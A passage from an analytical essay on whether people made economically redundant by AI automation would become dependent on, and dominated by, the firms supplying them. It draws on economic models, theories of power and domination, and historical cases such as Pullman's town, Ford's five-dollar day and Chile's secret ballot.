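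Paying people enough to live on would cost little. When capital reaches 100 in the middle column, giving everyone the old wage of 0.6 would take less than 3% of output. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that a very small tax would be enough. But he objects that Trammell and Patel assume, mostly without saying so, that human governments can still collect taxes, that property rights survive, and that people rather than AI systems own the capital. He also argues that redistribution to people without capital becomes a kind of charity "once those people have no leverage". On this view, the risk for the household is that no one will want to keep paying, even though the state could easily afford to.

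### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give the fullest argument that governments and companies would lose interest in paying. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies replace their staff from the bottom up. They stop hiring juniors, then dismiss the ones they have, then replace managers, and a few may eventually run without any human employees.
2. Money becomes more useful and talent less so. An investor now has to find gifted people and persuade them to join, but could simply pay for more copies of a gifted AI.
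3. States raise less from workers and more from AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine expect budgets to look more like Saudi Arabia's, where oil provides about 75%.
4. Investing in people stops paying. A school raises future tax revenue only if its pupils go on to earn something. Companies no longer have to attract staff, and in time they may sell mostly to one another.
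5. States that keep spending on their people fall behind rivals that spend the money on AI, so even generous governments come under pressure to cut back.

Drago and Laine conclude that most people would have no economic power with which to make demands, and would depend at best on charity.

People who no longer bring in revenue may not lose support. Drago and Laine themselves say that powerful organisations care about ordinary people both because they bring in money and because they affect who stays in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. Automation directly removes the first reason, but people keep the influence of their votes unless democracy also weakens.

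Most pensioners don't work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. If their votes were enough to explain this spending, Drago and Laine's argument would fail. But votes may not be enough, because workers also support pensions, which they expect to draw themselves, and pay for them through taxes. In the United States, payroll taxes fund the public pension system, so a collapse in wages would damage it. If nearly everyone in a country lived as pensioners do now, there would be no large group of workers to tax, but any party that threatened the payments would find it hard to win an election.

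Trammell and Patel think democracies would find redistribution easier after full automation, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage them to work. Drago and Laine are more pessimistic. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that only total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics have greatly reduced inequality. But that history mainly suggests that the gap between rich and poor is unlikely to narrow dramatically. A household only needs a reliable minimum, which many states already provide while remaining far from equal.

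Competition between states also seems less damaging than Drago and Laine suggest, at least if people ask for a modest amount. In Korinek and Suh's model, a fully automated economy eventually invests 56% of its output and grows by 18% a year. If a country diverted 3% of its output from investment to its citizens every year, growth would fall to 16.5%, and after 20 years its economy would be about a quarter smaller than that of a rival that diverted nothing. That might matter in a war. But a fixed payment that kept citizens fed and housed would cost much less, because it would shrink relative to output each year.

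Without votes, people would need another source of leverage. Trammell and Patel suggest that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that a society might spread enough of this destructive power to give everyone a say. Zvi endorses a reply from Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, that ordinary people would lose their capacity for useful violence along with their economic value. Kulveit's reply seems more plausible where a government has automated its police and army. A population able to threaten serious destruction would also endanger itself, so that threat is a poor substitute for the right to strike.

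### Oil states as a test

The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from natural resources and needs little tax from its citizens. Political scientists disagree about whether such income makes governments less accountable.

Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that dependence on oil exports does hinder democracy. He used a regression across 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to relate each country's democracy score to its earlier dependence on oil exports, adjusting for income, religion and its previous type of government. Countries that depended more on oil were less democratic, and this was true outside the Middle East as well. Ross found some support for three explanations: governments used oil money to keep taxes low and hand out benefits, they spent it on repression, and oil brought growth without the education and new kinds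 of work that often help people organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't separate the effect of oil from that of their other differences, and Saudi Arabia's monarchy came before its oil wealth. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They also compared how resource-rich countries developed with how they might have developed if they had followed the path of resource-poor neighbours. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and many of the estimates pointed towards slightly more democracy.

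Haber and Menaldo's design is better at ruling out fixed differences between countries, but it may average over two different periods. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies took much of the profit from oil until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. They reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did make autocracies less likely to become democratic after about 1980. If they are right, a resource's effect on politics depends on who collects the income. In the household's country, AI companies would be the first to collect the income from AI, as foreign companies once were with oil. The evidence since 1980 therefore applies best if the state takes a large part of that income in tax, as it does in the example.

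Dictatorship also doesn't always lead to neglect. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109 over the same period. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers become generous when they face a credible threat of revolt, which they think explains most of the Gulf monarchies' welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would survive AI surveillance and cheap military drones.

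Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that oil discoveries made most states less democratic but did not harm those that were already fairly democratic. This is encouraging for existing democracies, but Norway is a weak test of the intelligence curse because only about 30% of its state revenue comes from oil, so the government still depends on people who work and pay tax.

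The Gulf states are probably closer to the household's situation. In Qatar, citizens live comfortably on oil and gas revenue while migrants do most of the work, and the citizens cannot vote the ruling family out. This suggests that a government that hardly needs its citizens' labour may still treat them well for decades. It is much weaker evidence that the citizens could resist if the government stopped doing so. Even this comparison may be too optimistic, because Gulf governments know that oil could run out or lose its value, so they have some reason to develop their citizens' skills. Drago and Laine expect that AI will give governments no such reason.

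### What has happened to work so far

As of October 2026, nobody has observed AI replacing human work on a mass scale. The available studies find small or localised effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. But their data end in 2024, before companies began using coding agents widely.

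*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found a clearer effect among young people, using records from a large American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, had declined relative to that of young people in less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held up. Companies that replace their most junior staff first would produce this pattern, but so might companies that hired too many young programmers during the pandemic and then stopped. The study tries to adjust for shocks to particular companies but can't rule out every other cause.

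Forecasts of full automation vary widely. Trammell and Patel cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 25% chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2058 and a 50% chance by just after 2100. AI has advanced quickly since the survey, so many of the researchers might now give earlier dates. Drago and Laine quote the forecaster Matthew Barnett, who guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below what people need to live on before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

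Today's wages are only limited evidence about which of these forecasts is right, because in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages are still rising shortly before they collapse.

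## When depending on a provider puts people in its power

Premise 3 is that people with no wages and no other secure claim on the economy's output depend on the firms that supply them. Their needs and alternatives determine how dependent they are.

### Need and alternatives

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a theory of power from these two elements. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls as it becomes easier for B to get it elsewhere. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

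*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A).

The sociologist Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome by making a demand. A provider therefore has power even in years when it asks for nothing, and never having imposed conditions is weak evidence that it couldn't. The demand also need not relate to what the provider supplies. In one of Emerson's examples, somebody who depends on another person for love and respect lets that person draw him into crime. A food company could likewise use groceries to influence what the father posts about the clinic.

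Two parties usually depend on each other, so Emerson defines A's power advantage as A's power over B minus B's power over A. Automation widens a firm's advantage over its former workers because the firm no longer needs their work, while they still need food.

### The largest condition a provider can impose

Emerson left open exactly how need and alternatives combine, which he considered an empirical question. A simple sum gives an upper limit. Suppose the household values its provider's package at 100 and its best alternative at 95. It will accept a condition that costs it up to 5 and leave if the condition costs more. If the best alternative is worth only 20, it will accept a condition that costs it up to 80. In general,

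largest condition = *V* − *O*,

where *V* is the value of the package and *O*, the exit option, is the value of the best alternative after subtracting the cost of switching.

| The household's situation | Exit option | Largest condition |
|---|---|---|
| A rival offers nearly the same package | 95 | 5 |
| The same rival, but switching costs the household 10 | 85 | 15 |
| No rival, only an emergency ration | 20 | 80 |
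| Ten rivals with packages worth 95, all imposing the same condition | 20 (the ration) | 80 |

The household is equally well fed in all four cases until somebody imposes a condition, so nobody could tell from statistics on diet, housing or income which case it was in. People in a post-scarcity economy could therefore become both richer and more dependent if the package improved faster than the alternatives.

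The numbers cover whatever the household cares about, including the father's wish to criticise the clinic. If taking down his post would be a loss of 12 to him, a provider in the first row could not make him do it, but one in the second row could. Even with competition, a provider can impose small conditions, because a family that minds a kitchen camera only a little, say 3, will not move house over it. But the limit applies to all of a provider's conditions together, so after the camera this provider could add only conditions that total 2 or less.

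An exit option that is good in the long run can still be terrible in the short run. A rival clinic might be just as good once it has the grandmother's records, but if the transfer takes three weeks, the family has to consider how she would manage without her medication until then.

The sum assumes that the family is sure the provider would cut it off. If the family thinks the chance is *p* and cares only about average outcomes, it will accept a condition that leaves it worse off by up to *p*(*V* − *O*). With an exit option of 20, a one-in-ten chance is enough to make it accept a loss of 8. That is more than the 5 that a provider with a close rival could impose, even if the family fully believed its threat. A vague suspicion that critics sometimes have trouble with their deliveries might therefore be quite effective at getting families to accept conditions.

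### When every provider wants the same thing

The last row of the table has eleven providers, the household's own and ten rivals, but the family is no better protected than it would be under a monopoly. If every provider demands a kitchen camera, the family can't avoid the camera by changing grocers. Its protection depends on the best alternative that doesn't require a camera, which here is the emergency ration. Neither the number of firms nor a concentration index measures how good that alternative is.

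This can happen without a conspiracy if providers buy the same risk-scoring software, use the same insurer, copy each other's contracts or obey the same law. Each could truthfully say that customers were free to leave.

One provider that drops the condition can undo the arrangement. Suppose the camera makes the service worth 30 less to the family. Its present provider's service is worth 70 to it with the camera, and a rival's would be worth 95 without one, so the rival could charge up to 25 more and still win its business. Whether a rival will do this depends on how many families mind the camera, whether they have money to spend, and what the rival would lose without the footage. A shared supplier or insurer could also punish the rival for dropping the condition.

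### Why abundance cuts both ways

When production is cheap and automated, a provider usually loses very little by cutting off one person, which makes a threat to do so easier to believe. It doesn't lose a worker, and if competition keeps its price close to its cost, it loses hardly any profit. A monopolist that charges a lot for something that costs almost nothing to provide has slightly more to lose, but one household would still be a tiny part of its revenue.

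Cheap production also means that a rival, a town or a charity could provide for another household at almost no cost, which would raise the value of the household's exit option towards that of the original package. This second effect is probably stronger for goods that many suppliers can copy. Most of the provider's leverage would then come from whatever part of the package stays scarce. Suppose the household values its food at 40 and its flat at 60, and could get equally good food elsewhere but only a flat worth 20. Its alternatives are worth 60, compared with 100 for the original package, and the flat accounts for the entire difference.

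Abundance does not free people from a provider's power if a rival provider lacks land or machines, or if the manufacturer of its robots forbids the rival to serve people on a blacklist.

Emerson describes four ways in which the weaker party can restore some balance:

- It can want the goods less. That is possible with fashionable clothes but not with heart medication.
- It can find other suppliers.
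- It can make the stronger party value the relationship more, often by offering status. Emerson observes that prestige costs the giver little and that recipients value it highly. People whose work is worthless might still have admiration to offer the owners.
- It can form a coalition. One family that leaves costs the firm almost nothing, but a million families might cost it a lot.

Emerson distinguishes these from what he calls cost reduction, in which people change their values so that obeying hurts less. A family that has learned to like the camera suffers less from it but is just as exposed to the next demand. Philosophers use the term adaptive preference for a preference that has adjusted to limited options.

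### Withholding as coercion

The law professor Robert Hale argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), a review of an economics textbook, that refusing to do business with people can coerce them. He wrote that property law protects owners from violence but also forbids everyone else to use the property peacefully without the owner's consent. No law forbids eating in general, but a person without property may not eat any particular food, farm any particular field or use any particular machine unless its owner consents. Each owner can set the terms, and if they all refuse, the person starves. By this reasoning, a company that stops supplying a family may be coercing it, even if the company has only declined to do business.

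Hale's theory already takes into account how bad a person's alternatives are. He pointed out that an employer's threat to withhold wages is more effective the harder it is to get another job. Even someone buying a five-cent bag of peanuts pays to avoid something worse, either going without or accepting another seller's terms. If both were worse than losing five cents, the seller could charge more.

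Coercion in Hale's economy is mutual. Employers have to keep workers fit for work, just as they have to feed their horses, and workers get more than this if the employer is generous or if they can threaten to leave. Customers can threaten to withhold their money. A household in the post-scarcity economy can only threaten to withhold its money, which comes from the state.

"Delete the post or lose your groceries" sounds like a threat, while "we give discounts to customers who speak well of us" sounds like an offer. Hale thought people usually tell the two apart by whether the speaker has a duty to supply the thing anyway. He imagines a driver who offers, for a thousand dollars, to take care not to run somebody over. We call this a threat because the driver owes us that care for free. By the same reasoning, withholding groceries is a threat if people have a right to them, and otherwise a refusal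 to trade. So we can't use the word "coercion" to settle whether people should have that right, because we have to answer that question before we can apply the word. Hale chose to use it without moral judgement.

Hale's definition of coercion covers far too much to serve as a criticism. Under it, someone who refuses to work without pay is coercing the employer, as Hale accepts, and someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient. Hale shows that ownership gives leverage over people who need the thing owned. To judge whether that leverage is objectionable, we also have to know how much people would lose by refusing the owner's conditions and how far those conditions reach into the rest of their lives.

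### Power that nobody uses

A provider might have great leverage over a household and never use it. Under Isaiah Berlin's theory of liberty as the absence of interference, the household would then be free. Neorepublicans, who take their idea of freedom from ancient Rome, disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with a slaver who leaves the people he enslaves alone. They are still unfree, because he could interfere whenever he liked.

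The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of this view. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he says that an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates someone's choice if it can interfere more or less at will. An employer who can fire people for their political opinions dominates their choice to speak, even if the employer lets everyone speak freely at election time, because they speak with the employer's permission.

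Pettit objects to some of these powers more than others. He is concerned with basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to get material resources. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Protection need not be absolute, and trivial penalties may not matter. A provider that could impose a loss of 5 would probably pass, while one that could impose a loss of 80 would fail unless something else restrained it.

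Elizabeth Anderson applied similar ideas to the workplace in *Private Government* (2017). She uses "government" to mean any arrangement in which some people can give others orders and punish those who disobey. It is private if the people under it have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that those in charge consider their interests. She argues that many American employers govern their workers this way, sometimes even outside working hours. Some employers in company towns also used their position to influence how workers voted.

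Anderson was partly answering the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who had argued in 1972 that an employer has no more authority over a worker than a customer has over a grocer, because either side can stop dealing with the other. Anderson replied that this is like denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. The exit sum supports her reply, since both sides may be free to leave, but one may lose 80 by leaving and the other almost nothing. In the household's case the provider is the stronger party, and a provider that can tell its customers how to live would be a private government even though it employs none of them.

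It is less clear that a refusal to supply someone counts as interference. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, discusses drivers who give lifts to white hitchhikers but not black ones. He thinks the refusals are unjust but do not interfere with anyone's choice. A company that declines a new customer resembles these drivers. A company that evicts a family or cuts off their medication takes away something the family has arranged their life around, which fits Pettit's definition of interference better. Hale would say that even the first company relies on the law to keep people away from its goods.

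Pettit also notes that new technology can make hard-earned skills worthless without anybody intending harm. He wants welfare laws to give people in this position the resources to exercise their basic liberties, partly so that others cannot use their plight to push them into contracts that would leave them dominated.

### Four kinds of provider

Suppose a generous company supplies everything the household needs, asks for nothing and has no rival. On the non-interference view, nothing is wrong. For Pettit, the company dominates the household, even if the household doesn't know it. He compares this to Nora's position in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where the law gives even a kind husband power over his wife. The household also has practical reasons to worry. The founder may die or sell the company, and the father may stop criticising the clinic just in case, even though no one has asked him to.

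Suppose the law now lets the company cut people off only for not paying, and only after a court hearing. The household's exit option is still worth 20, but the company can no longer use the gap as it likes. Pettit thinks effective laws can end domination just by existing, much as antibodies make a person immune. In a similar case from Emerson, a dean can make a professor hand in grades on time but not polish the dean's car, because colleagues would support the first demand and oppose the second. A legal right gives the household that kind of support against its provider. It protects the household much less if the contract also lets the company cut people off for "misuse", or if the hearing takes six months and the household runs out of food in a week.

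A state could also buy what the firms produce and distribute it, but households would then depend on officials. Hale warned that moving control over a factory from its owner to public officials or a union merely transfers the power to constrain others to different people, though he thought the transfer might increase or reduce everyone's freedom to act in practice. Pettit accepts that a state can dominate its citizens, but argued in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that it does not if they share equally in controlling it. Whether state distribution is an improvement therefore depends on whether voters can remove the officials and whether the officials can refuse to feed people who vote against them.

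The state also depends on the firms, but it has more power over them than a household does. Hale points out that owners can withhold their property because the government enforces their claim to it. If food companies refused to supply food, the government could stop enforcing that claim and take over the farms. This would not work quickly if the companies could disable the machines remotely. Hale described workers' ability to withhold their labour as an actual power that the law neither creates nor destroys, and a remote off switch would give firms something similar. The state's own exit option would then depend on having people or software that could run the farms.

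A cartel of polite firms is the most difficult case. Suppose ten providers treat everyone courteously and have never refused a customer, but have agreed that if one of them bans someone, all ten will refuse that person. Pettit's theory implies that the firms, as a group, dominate their customers even if no one has been banned. He counts a team with ready-made plans as an agent, such as a crew of lifeguards who know in advance how to respond to each kind of emergency. A group can also dominate someone without a formal agreement. If hostile racists fill a café and each knows that the others would back him in throwing a visitor out, the group dominates the visitor.

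But if the ten firms merely use the same scoring software, and none of them realises that a bad score from one leads to refusal by all, Pettit would not say they dominate anyone, because he thinks an agent must be aware of its power to have it. The software company might dominate the customers if it knew. A family with a bad score sees its exit option fall to 20 whether or not anyone knows. Emerson's theory is more useful here, since we can use it to measure how exposed the family is without first having to find somebody to blame.

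### Whether the possibility of interference is enough

Niko Kolodny's main objection to Pettit, made in *The Pecking Order* (2023), is that if the mere possibility of interference counted as domination, no one could escape it. Any large enough group of people could band together against me, however unlikely that is, so almost everyone would dominate me. A state strong enough to stop them could interfere with me as well. A family with fifty competing grocers would then be no freer than one with a single grocer, since the fifty might unite.

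Pettit replies that I am dominated when an existing agent can interfere with me, but not when such an agent might merely come to exist. That possibility is a risk, to worry about in proportion to its probability. This reply saves the theory from absurdity and gives the right answer for the fifty grocers. It is less reassuring when there are two providers whose owners could agree on a blacklist in one phone call. On Pettit's account, the pair does not dominate anyone before the call, but the family would be unwise to think itself much safer than if it depended on one firm.

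In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Dorothea Gädeke (2020) considers a mugger in a park who can interfere with a passer-by at will for a few minutes. If that capacity alone is enough for domination, the concept may be too broad to capture domination as a social reality, so Gädeke reserves the term for power that comes from lasting social positions. A sole provider of food and housing would still dominate people in this sense, because its power lasts for years and rests on property law.

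Kolodny suspects that the idea of domination mixes a concern about protection from invasion with a separate concern about social hierarchy. He puts more weight on the second, and holds that only human beings can be superior or inferior to one another, so the household's complaint about hierarchy would be against the people who run the company, not the company itself. He also thinks a hierarchy is less objectionable if it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape. A sole provider's power over food and housing is none of these, so he and Pettit would probably both object to it. They might disagree about the generous provider, since Pettit argues that, on Kolodny's theory, the goodwill of the powerful could solve the problem without any change in the law.

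Other critics accept only part of the republican claim. As *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* explains, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think people are unfree when options or combinations of options are closed to them, even if nobody threatens them. If the provider would cut the family off over the post, the father is less free because he can't both publish it and keep the groceries. If the provider would do nothing, he can do both, and its unused power doesn't reduce his freedom. On this view, the concept of domination adds nothing to our understanding of freedom. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Cécile Laborde (2024) sets out a related objection, that freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on whether it is possible.

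Lovett and Pettit (2019) answer in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that republicans care about probability too, since they want institutions that make people's protection from domination as likely as possible. The two sides still disagree about power that almost certainly will not be used. The critics have a point here, because a family with a reliably kind provider is much better off than one with a cruel provider, and a theory that called both equally unfree would miss most of what matters to the families.

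Over a lifetime, however, the difference between the two views shrinks. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a kind provider comes under owners who would use its power. The chance that this happens at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Even someone who cares only about the probability of interference would have good reason to want a second supplier or an enforceable right to food before the new owners arrive.

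## What happened where one provider controlled people's livelihoods

Premise 4 is that dependence lets a provider set conditions on how people live. The gap between what a household gets now and its best alternative limits what the provider can ask for, but the provider may ask for much less or fail to get what it asks for. Employers, landowners and politicians have often controlled other people's livelihoods, and there is some evidence about what they got in return.

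### Rents, wages and the company store

In 1880 the manufacturer George Pullman started building a town outside Chicago for the people who made his railway carriages. His company owned the houses, shops, church and library, and it would not sell land to the residents. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Strike Commission* (1894), Pullman said that selling lots would have let in the "baneful elements" he wanted to keep away from his workshops. The economist Richard Ely visited when the town had about 8,000 residents, and reported in *Pullman* (1885) that none of them dared to say openly what they thought of it.

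The rents caused little trouble until the depression of 1893. Over the following months, according to the United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike* (1894), the company cut wages by about 25% but left rents and managers' salaries unchanged. The town's rents were 20 to 25% higher than those for similar homes nearby, leaving aside its looks and sanitation. A worker who earned $60 a month and paid $15 in rent before the cut would have had $45 left, and $30 after it.

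Workers did not have to live in the town. Pullman testified that 563 of his shop employees owned their homes and that another 560 lived outside. But the commission thought tenants stayed for fear of losing work, because people supposed that the company favoured its own tenants when work was slack. A tenant who found a cheaper flat in the next suburb therefore had a reason not to take it, since he might lose his job if he moved. The household in the example is in a similar position. One company supplies its food and owns its flat, so a rival grocer is little help if changing grocers could put the lease at risk.

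The company was probably overcharging on rent by less than 20 to 25%. A local estate agent told the commission that a six-room Pullman house at $17 was better than the ones he let for $10 to $12, which had no sewers and sometimes had water on the land. Pullman said his housing now earned a net return of only 3.82%, when he had planned for 6%. Much of the rent seems to have paid for good drains, flower beds and lakes, which Pullman had chosen for the residents. The commission said the attractive surroundings had little money value to people who lacked bread.

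The company also paid a doctor to treat injured workers. He collected their written statements about how they were hurt, urged them to accept the company's settlement, and usually testified for the company if they sued. The United States Strike Commission, in *Pullman's Palace Car Company*, found no evidence that he had abused his patients' confidence, but thought the arrangement very well designed to protect the company from lawsuits. If the father in the example wanted to sue over the grandmother's medication, her medical records would belong to a clinic with a similar conflict of interest.

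Pullman's workers went on strike on 11 May 1894. According to the National Park Service's *The Strike of 1894*, the company could wait out the strike because it was still earning income from carriages it had already leased out. In the year to July 1894 it paid $2.88 million in dividends, up from $2.52 million the year before, while its wage bill fell from $7.2 million to $4.5 million. Part of that fall came from the strike, which closed the workshops for the last eleven weeks of that financial year. For a few months, at least, the company could make money without most of its workforce, much as an automated firm could.

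The strikers therefore needed help from people whose work was harder to do without. The American Railway Union, with about 150,000 members, refused to handle Pullman carriages and crippled rail traffic across the country. The railways hired replacements, and the federal government obtained an injunction and sent in troops. Dozens of people died, and the boycott collapsed in mid-July. Changing employers would not have helped the railway workers much. Teaching American History's *Report on the Chicago Strike* reprints the commission's finding that the 24 railways in Chicago had stopped competing with one another for switchmen and had become "virtually one" employer.

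Many of the strikers were destitute, but the company made little effort to evict them or collect their unpaid rent. The Attorney General of Illinois challenged the company's right to own a town, and in 1898 the state's Supreme Court ordered it to sell all its non-industrial land (the opinion is available from the Caselaw Access Project). The company did not sell most of the town until 1907, thirteen years after the strike.

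Coal companies in the early 1900s often owned both the miners' houses and the nearest store. Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, found that company stores in nonunion areas generally charged about as much as independent stores nearby, and that miners were generally not in debt to them. Prices could be higher at isolated mines, but higher wages may have made up the difference. These findings give little support to the popular belief that company stores overcharged miners until their debts tied them to the mine.

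Mines had to compete for workers, which limited what they could charge them. A mine gained little by overcharging for flour if it had to raise wages to keep its miners. In a later survey of American labour markets, Fishback (1998) describes workers around 1900 as mobile, with high turnover. A passage reproduced in Bet On It's *Unfettered* adds that company rents were similar to or lower than rents in many cities, and that a mine with a bad reputation would have had trouble recruiting.

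This evidence is mostly about prices, which would not reflect the companies' harshest condition, that miners could lose their homes if they went on strike. According to *The Company Town*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, coal companies commonly evicted strikers, and sometimes stopped pedlars and independent stores' deliveries from entering the town. Mines competed over pay, but presumably every mine owner wanted to avoid strikes, so a miner who moved would probably have found another landlord ready to evict him for striking. The coal towns are good evidence that competition for workers can prevent overcharging, but much weaker evidence that it prevents companies from imposing conditions on workers' behaviour.

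### Conditions on private life

The closest precedent for a provider telling people how to live is the Ford Motor Company's five-dollar day. In January 1914 Ford announced it would pay workers five dollars a day, roughly twice their previous pay. According to the publisher's description of *The Five Dollar Day*, a history of the scheme, half was wages and half was "profits", which workers received only if they met the company's standards of efficiency and home life.

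Ford's Sociological Department decided which workers qualified for the company's profit-sharing scheme. Loizedes and Sonnad's *Fordist Applied Research* dates the department to 1913 and describes how it grew once it had to collect data for the scheme. Its investigators visited homes, checked bank deposits, and monitored divorce filings and children's school attendance, according to The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan. According to a biographer quoted in Jalopnik's *When Henry Ford's Benevolent Secret Police Ruled His Workers*, a worker had to be thrifty and continent, keep his home neat and his children healthy, and be married if he was under 22.

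Ford got this leverage by paying generously, which made its workers both richer and more dependent on the company. If Ford had paid $2.50 a day like other employers, a worker who disliked the inspections could have left without losing pay. At five dollars a day, he stood to lose half his income.

The scheme's effect on workers' lives is hard to judge. There was no comparison group, the department had an interest in reporting success, and a worker could tidy his house for an inspection without changing much else. The scheme also did not last. SNAC's *Ford Motor Company. Sociological Dept*, an archival profile, records that Henry Ford's support waned and that the department's head, a minister named Samuel Marquis, resigned in January 1921. American consumer prices had roughly doubled since 1914, so five dollars bought about half as much, and the threat of losing part of it was probably less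 frightening.

A randomised trial in Malawi, reported in *Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011), gives a much better measure of the effect of attaching a condition to a payment. The researchers offered one group of teenage girls and their families money only if the girl attended school, offered a second group money unconditionally, and gave a control group nothing. The girls' own payments ranged from $1 to $5. The researchers adjusted the unconditional payments for school fees so that both groups were offered the same amount, and analysed the results for 2,284 schoolgirls over two years.

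The unconditional payments reduced dropping out by only 43% as much as the conditional payments did. Girls with conditional payments also did better in English reading comprehension. But teenage marriage and pregnancy were much rarer among girls with unconditional payments, entirely because of the effect on girls who had left school. Those girls kept their payments, whereas girls who left school under the condition lost theirs, just when the money could have helped them put off marriage.

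Most of these effects did not last after the payments ended. Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2019) found in *When the Money Runs Out* that the reductions in pregnancy, early marriage and HIV among girls who received unconditional payments quickly disappeared. Conditional payments had lasting effects on education and fertility for girls who had been out of school when the programme began, but not on other outcomes. A provider that wanted lasting obedience would probably have to keep paying, unless the required behaviour, like going to school, changed people permanently.

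The Malawian families had managed before the programme, so they did not depend on it the way the household depends on its provider. Many of them may also have approved of the condition. The trial is good evidence that even a small payment can change behaviour if somebody checks whether recipients comply, but it did not test what people would accept to keep their only supply of food.

### Votes and who could see them

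Many farm workers in Chile were *inquilinos*, who lived on a landlord's estate under a long-term, often hereditary arrangement. Until 1958, political parties printed their own ballot papers, so a landlord could hand a worker the right paper and have somebody watch him cast it. A reform that year introduced a single official ballot, which voters marked in secret.

In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2008) compared how localities voted before and after the reform. Before it, the right-wing parties, which had traditionally represented landowners, did much better in places where more people worked under such patrons. Afterwards, this difference "completely disappeared".

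After 1958, landlords could still evict workers, but the secret ballot hid how each worker voted. Suppose a worker would lose 80 units if evicted, and the landlord still has a one in twenty chance of finding out how he voted. If the worker cares only about average outcomes, he would give up at most 4 units to avoid that risk, which is less than a provider with a close rival could demand. A secret ballot can therefore protect a worker's vote about as well as competition can, even if he has nowhere else to go.

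Rural Chile was also changing in other ways around 1958. For example, new parties were competing for farm workers' votes, which might have produced similar figures if those parties made most of their progress on the big estates. But votes changed where and when Baland and Robinson predicted, so the secret ballot is the most plausible explanation.

Bellemare's *Land and Politics* describes a follow-up study in which Baland and Robinson found that, around the time of the reform, land prices fell by about 26% in areas where the *inquilino* system predominated. Buyers had apparently been paying partly for the votes that came with an estate. They may also have feared that the newly free voters would elect a government that would break up the estates, but in that case too, the value of the land depended on controlling votes.

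*Land and Power* also offers a theory of how employers gain this power. An employer who cannot watch workers all day may pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they work hard to keep the job. The employer can then threaten to take away the extra pay over something unrelated to work, such as how they vote. A firm could likewise gain leverage over families by selling them a good service, and only later find a political use for it.

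A secret ballot doesn't hide whether someone voted. Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi surveyed employers and workers around Russia's 2011 parliamentary elections for *Political Machines at Work* and found that just under a quarter of employers had engaged in some form of political mobilisation. In a later paper, Reuter, Frye and Szakonyi estimated that up to 25% of employed voters were affected, based partly on list experiments. In these, people report only how many statements on a list are true of them, so they can admit to something sensitive without revealing which statements are true.

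Firms that were vulnerable to state pressure, for example because they depended on the state financially, were more likely to do this. The government could pressure employers, who could then pressure their workers. In the household's country, the state depends on two companies for most of its revenue, so they could probably resist such pressure better, or apply some of their own.

Monitoring and leverage can partly substitute for each other. Employers with less leverage over their employees may add active monitoring to intimidation, according to PoliSciData's *Carrots vs. Sticks in Russian Elections*, which summarises another study by the same researchers.

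*Vote Mobilization at Work* found that employers mobilising workers to vote raises turnout in Russia but reduces support among the general public, who mostly disapprove of the practice. Free media make it rarer, because the public is more likely to find out. Employees often dislike it too, and surveys in eight lower- and middle-income countries, summarised by the University of Oxford, found that many see it as coercive. The Russian surveys are better evidence of how often employers try to mobilise workers than of how many people vote differently as a result.

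### Water, favours and gratitude

Politicians can gain leverage over people who do not work for them by handing out favours, such as medicine, or water during a drought, in exchange for votes. This is called clientelism. The *Online Appendix for “Vulnerability and Clientelism”*, by Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, starts from a theory in which these favours work as informal insurance against sudden losses. A politician who wins votes this way has a reason to undermine any policy that would make people safe without the favours.

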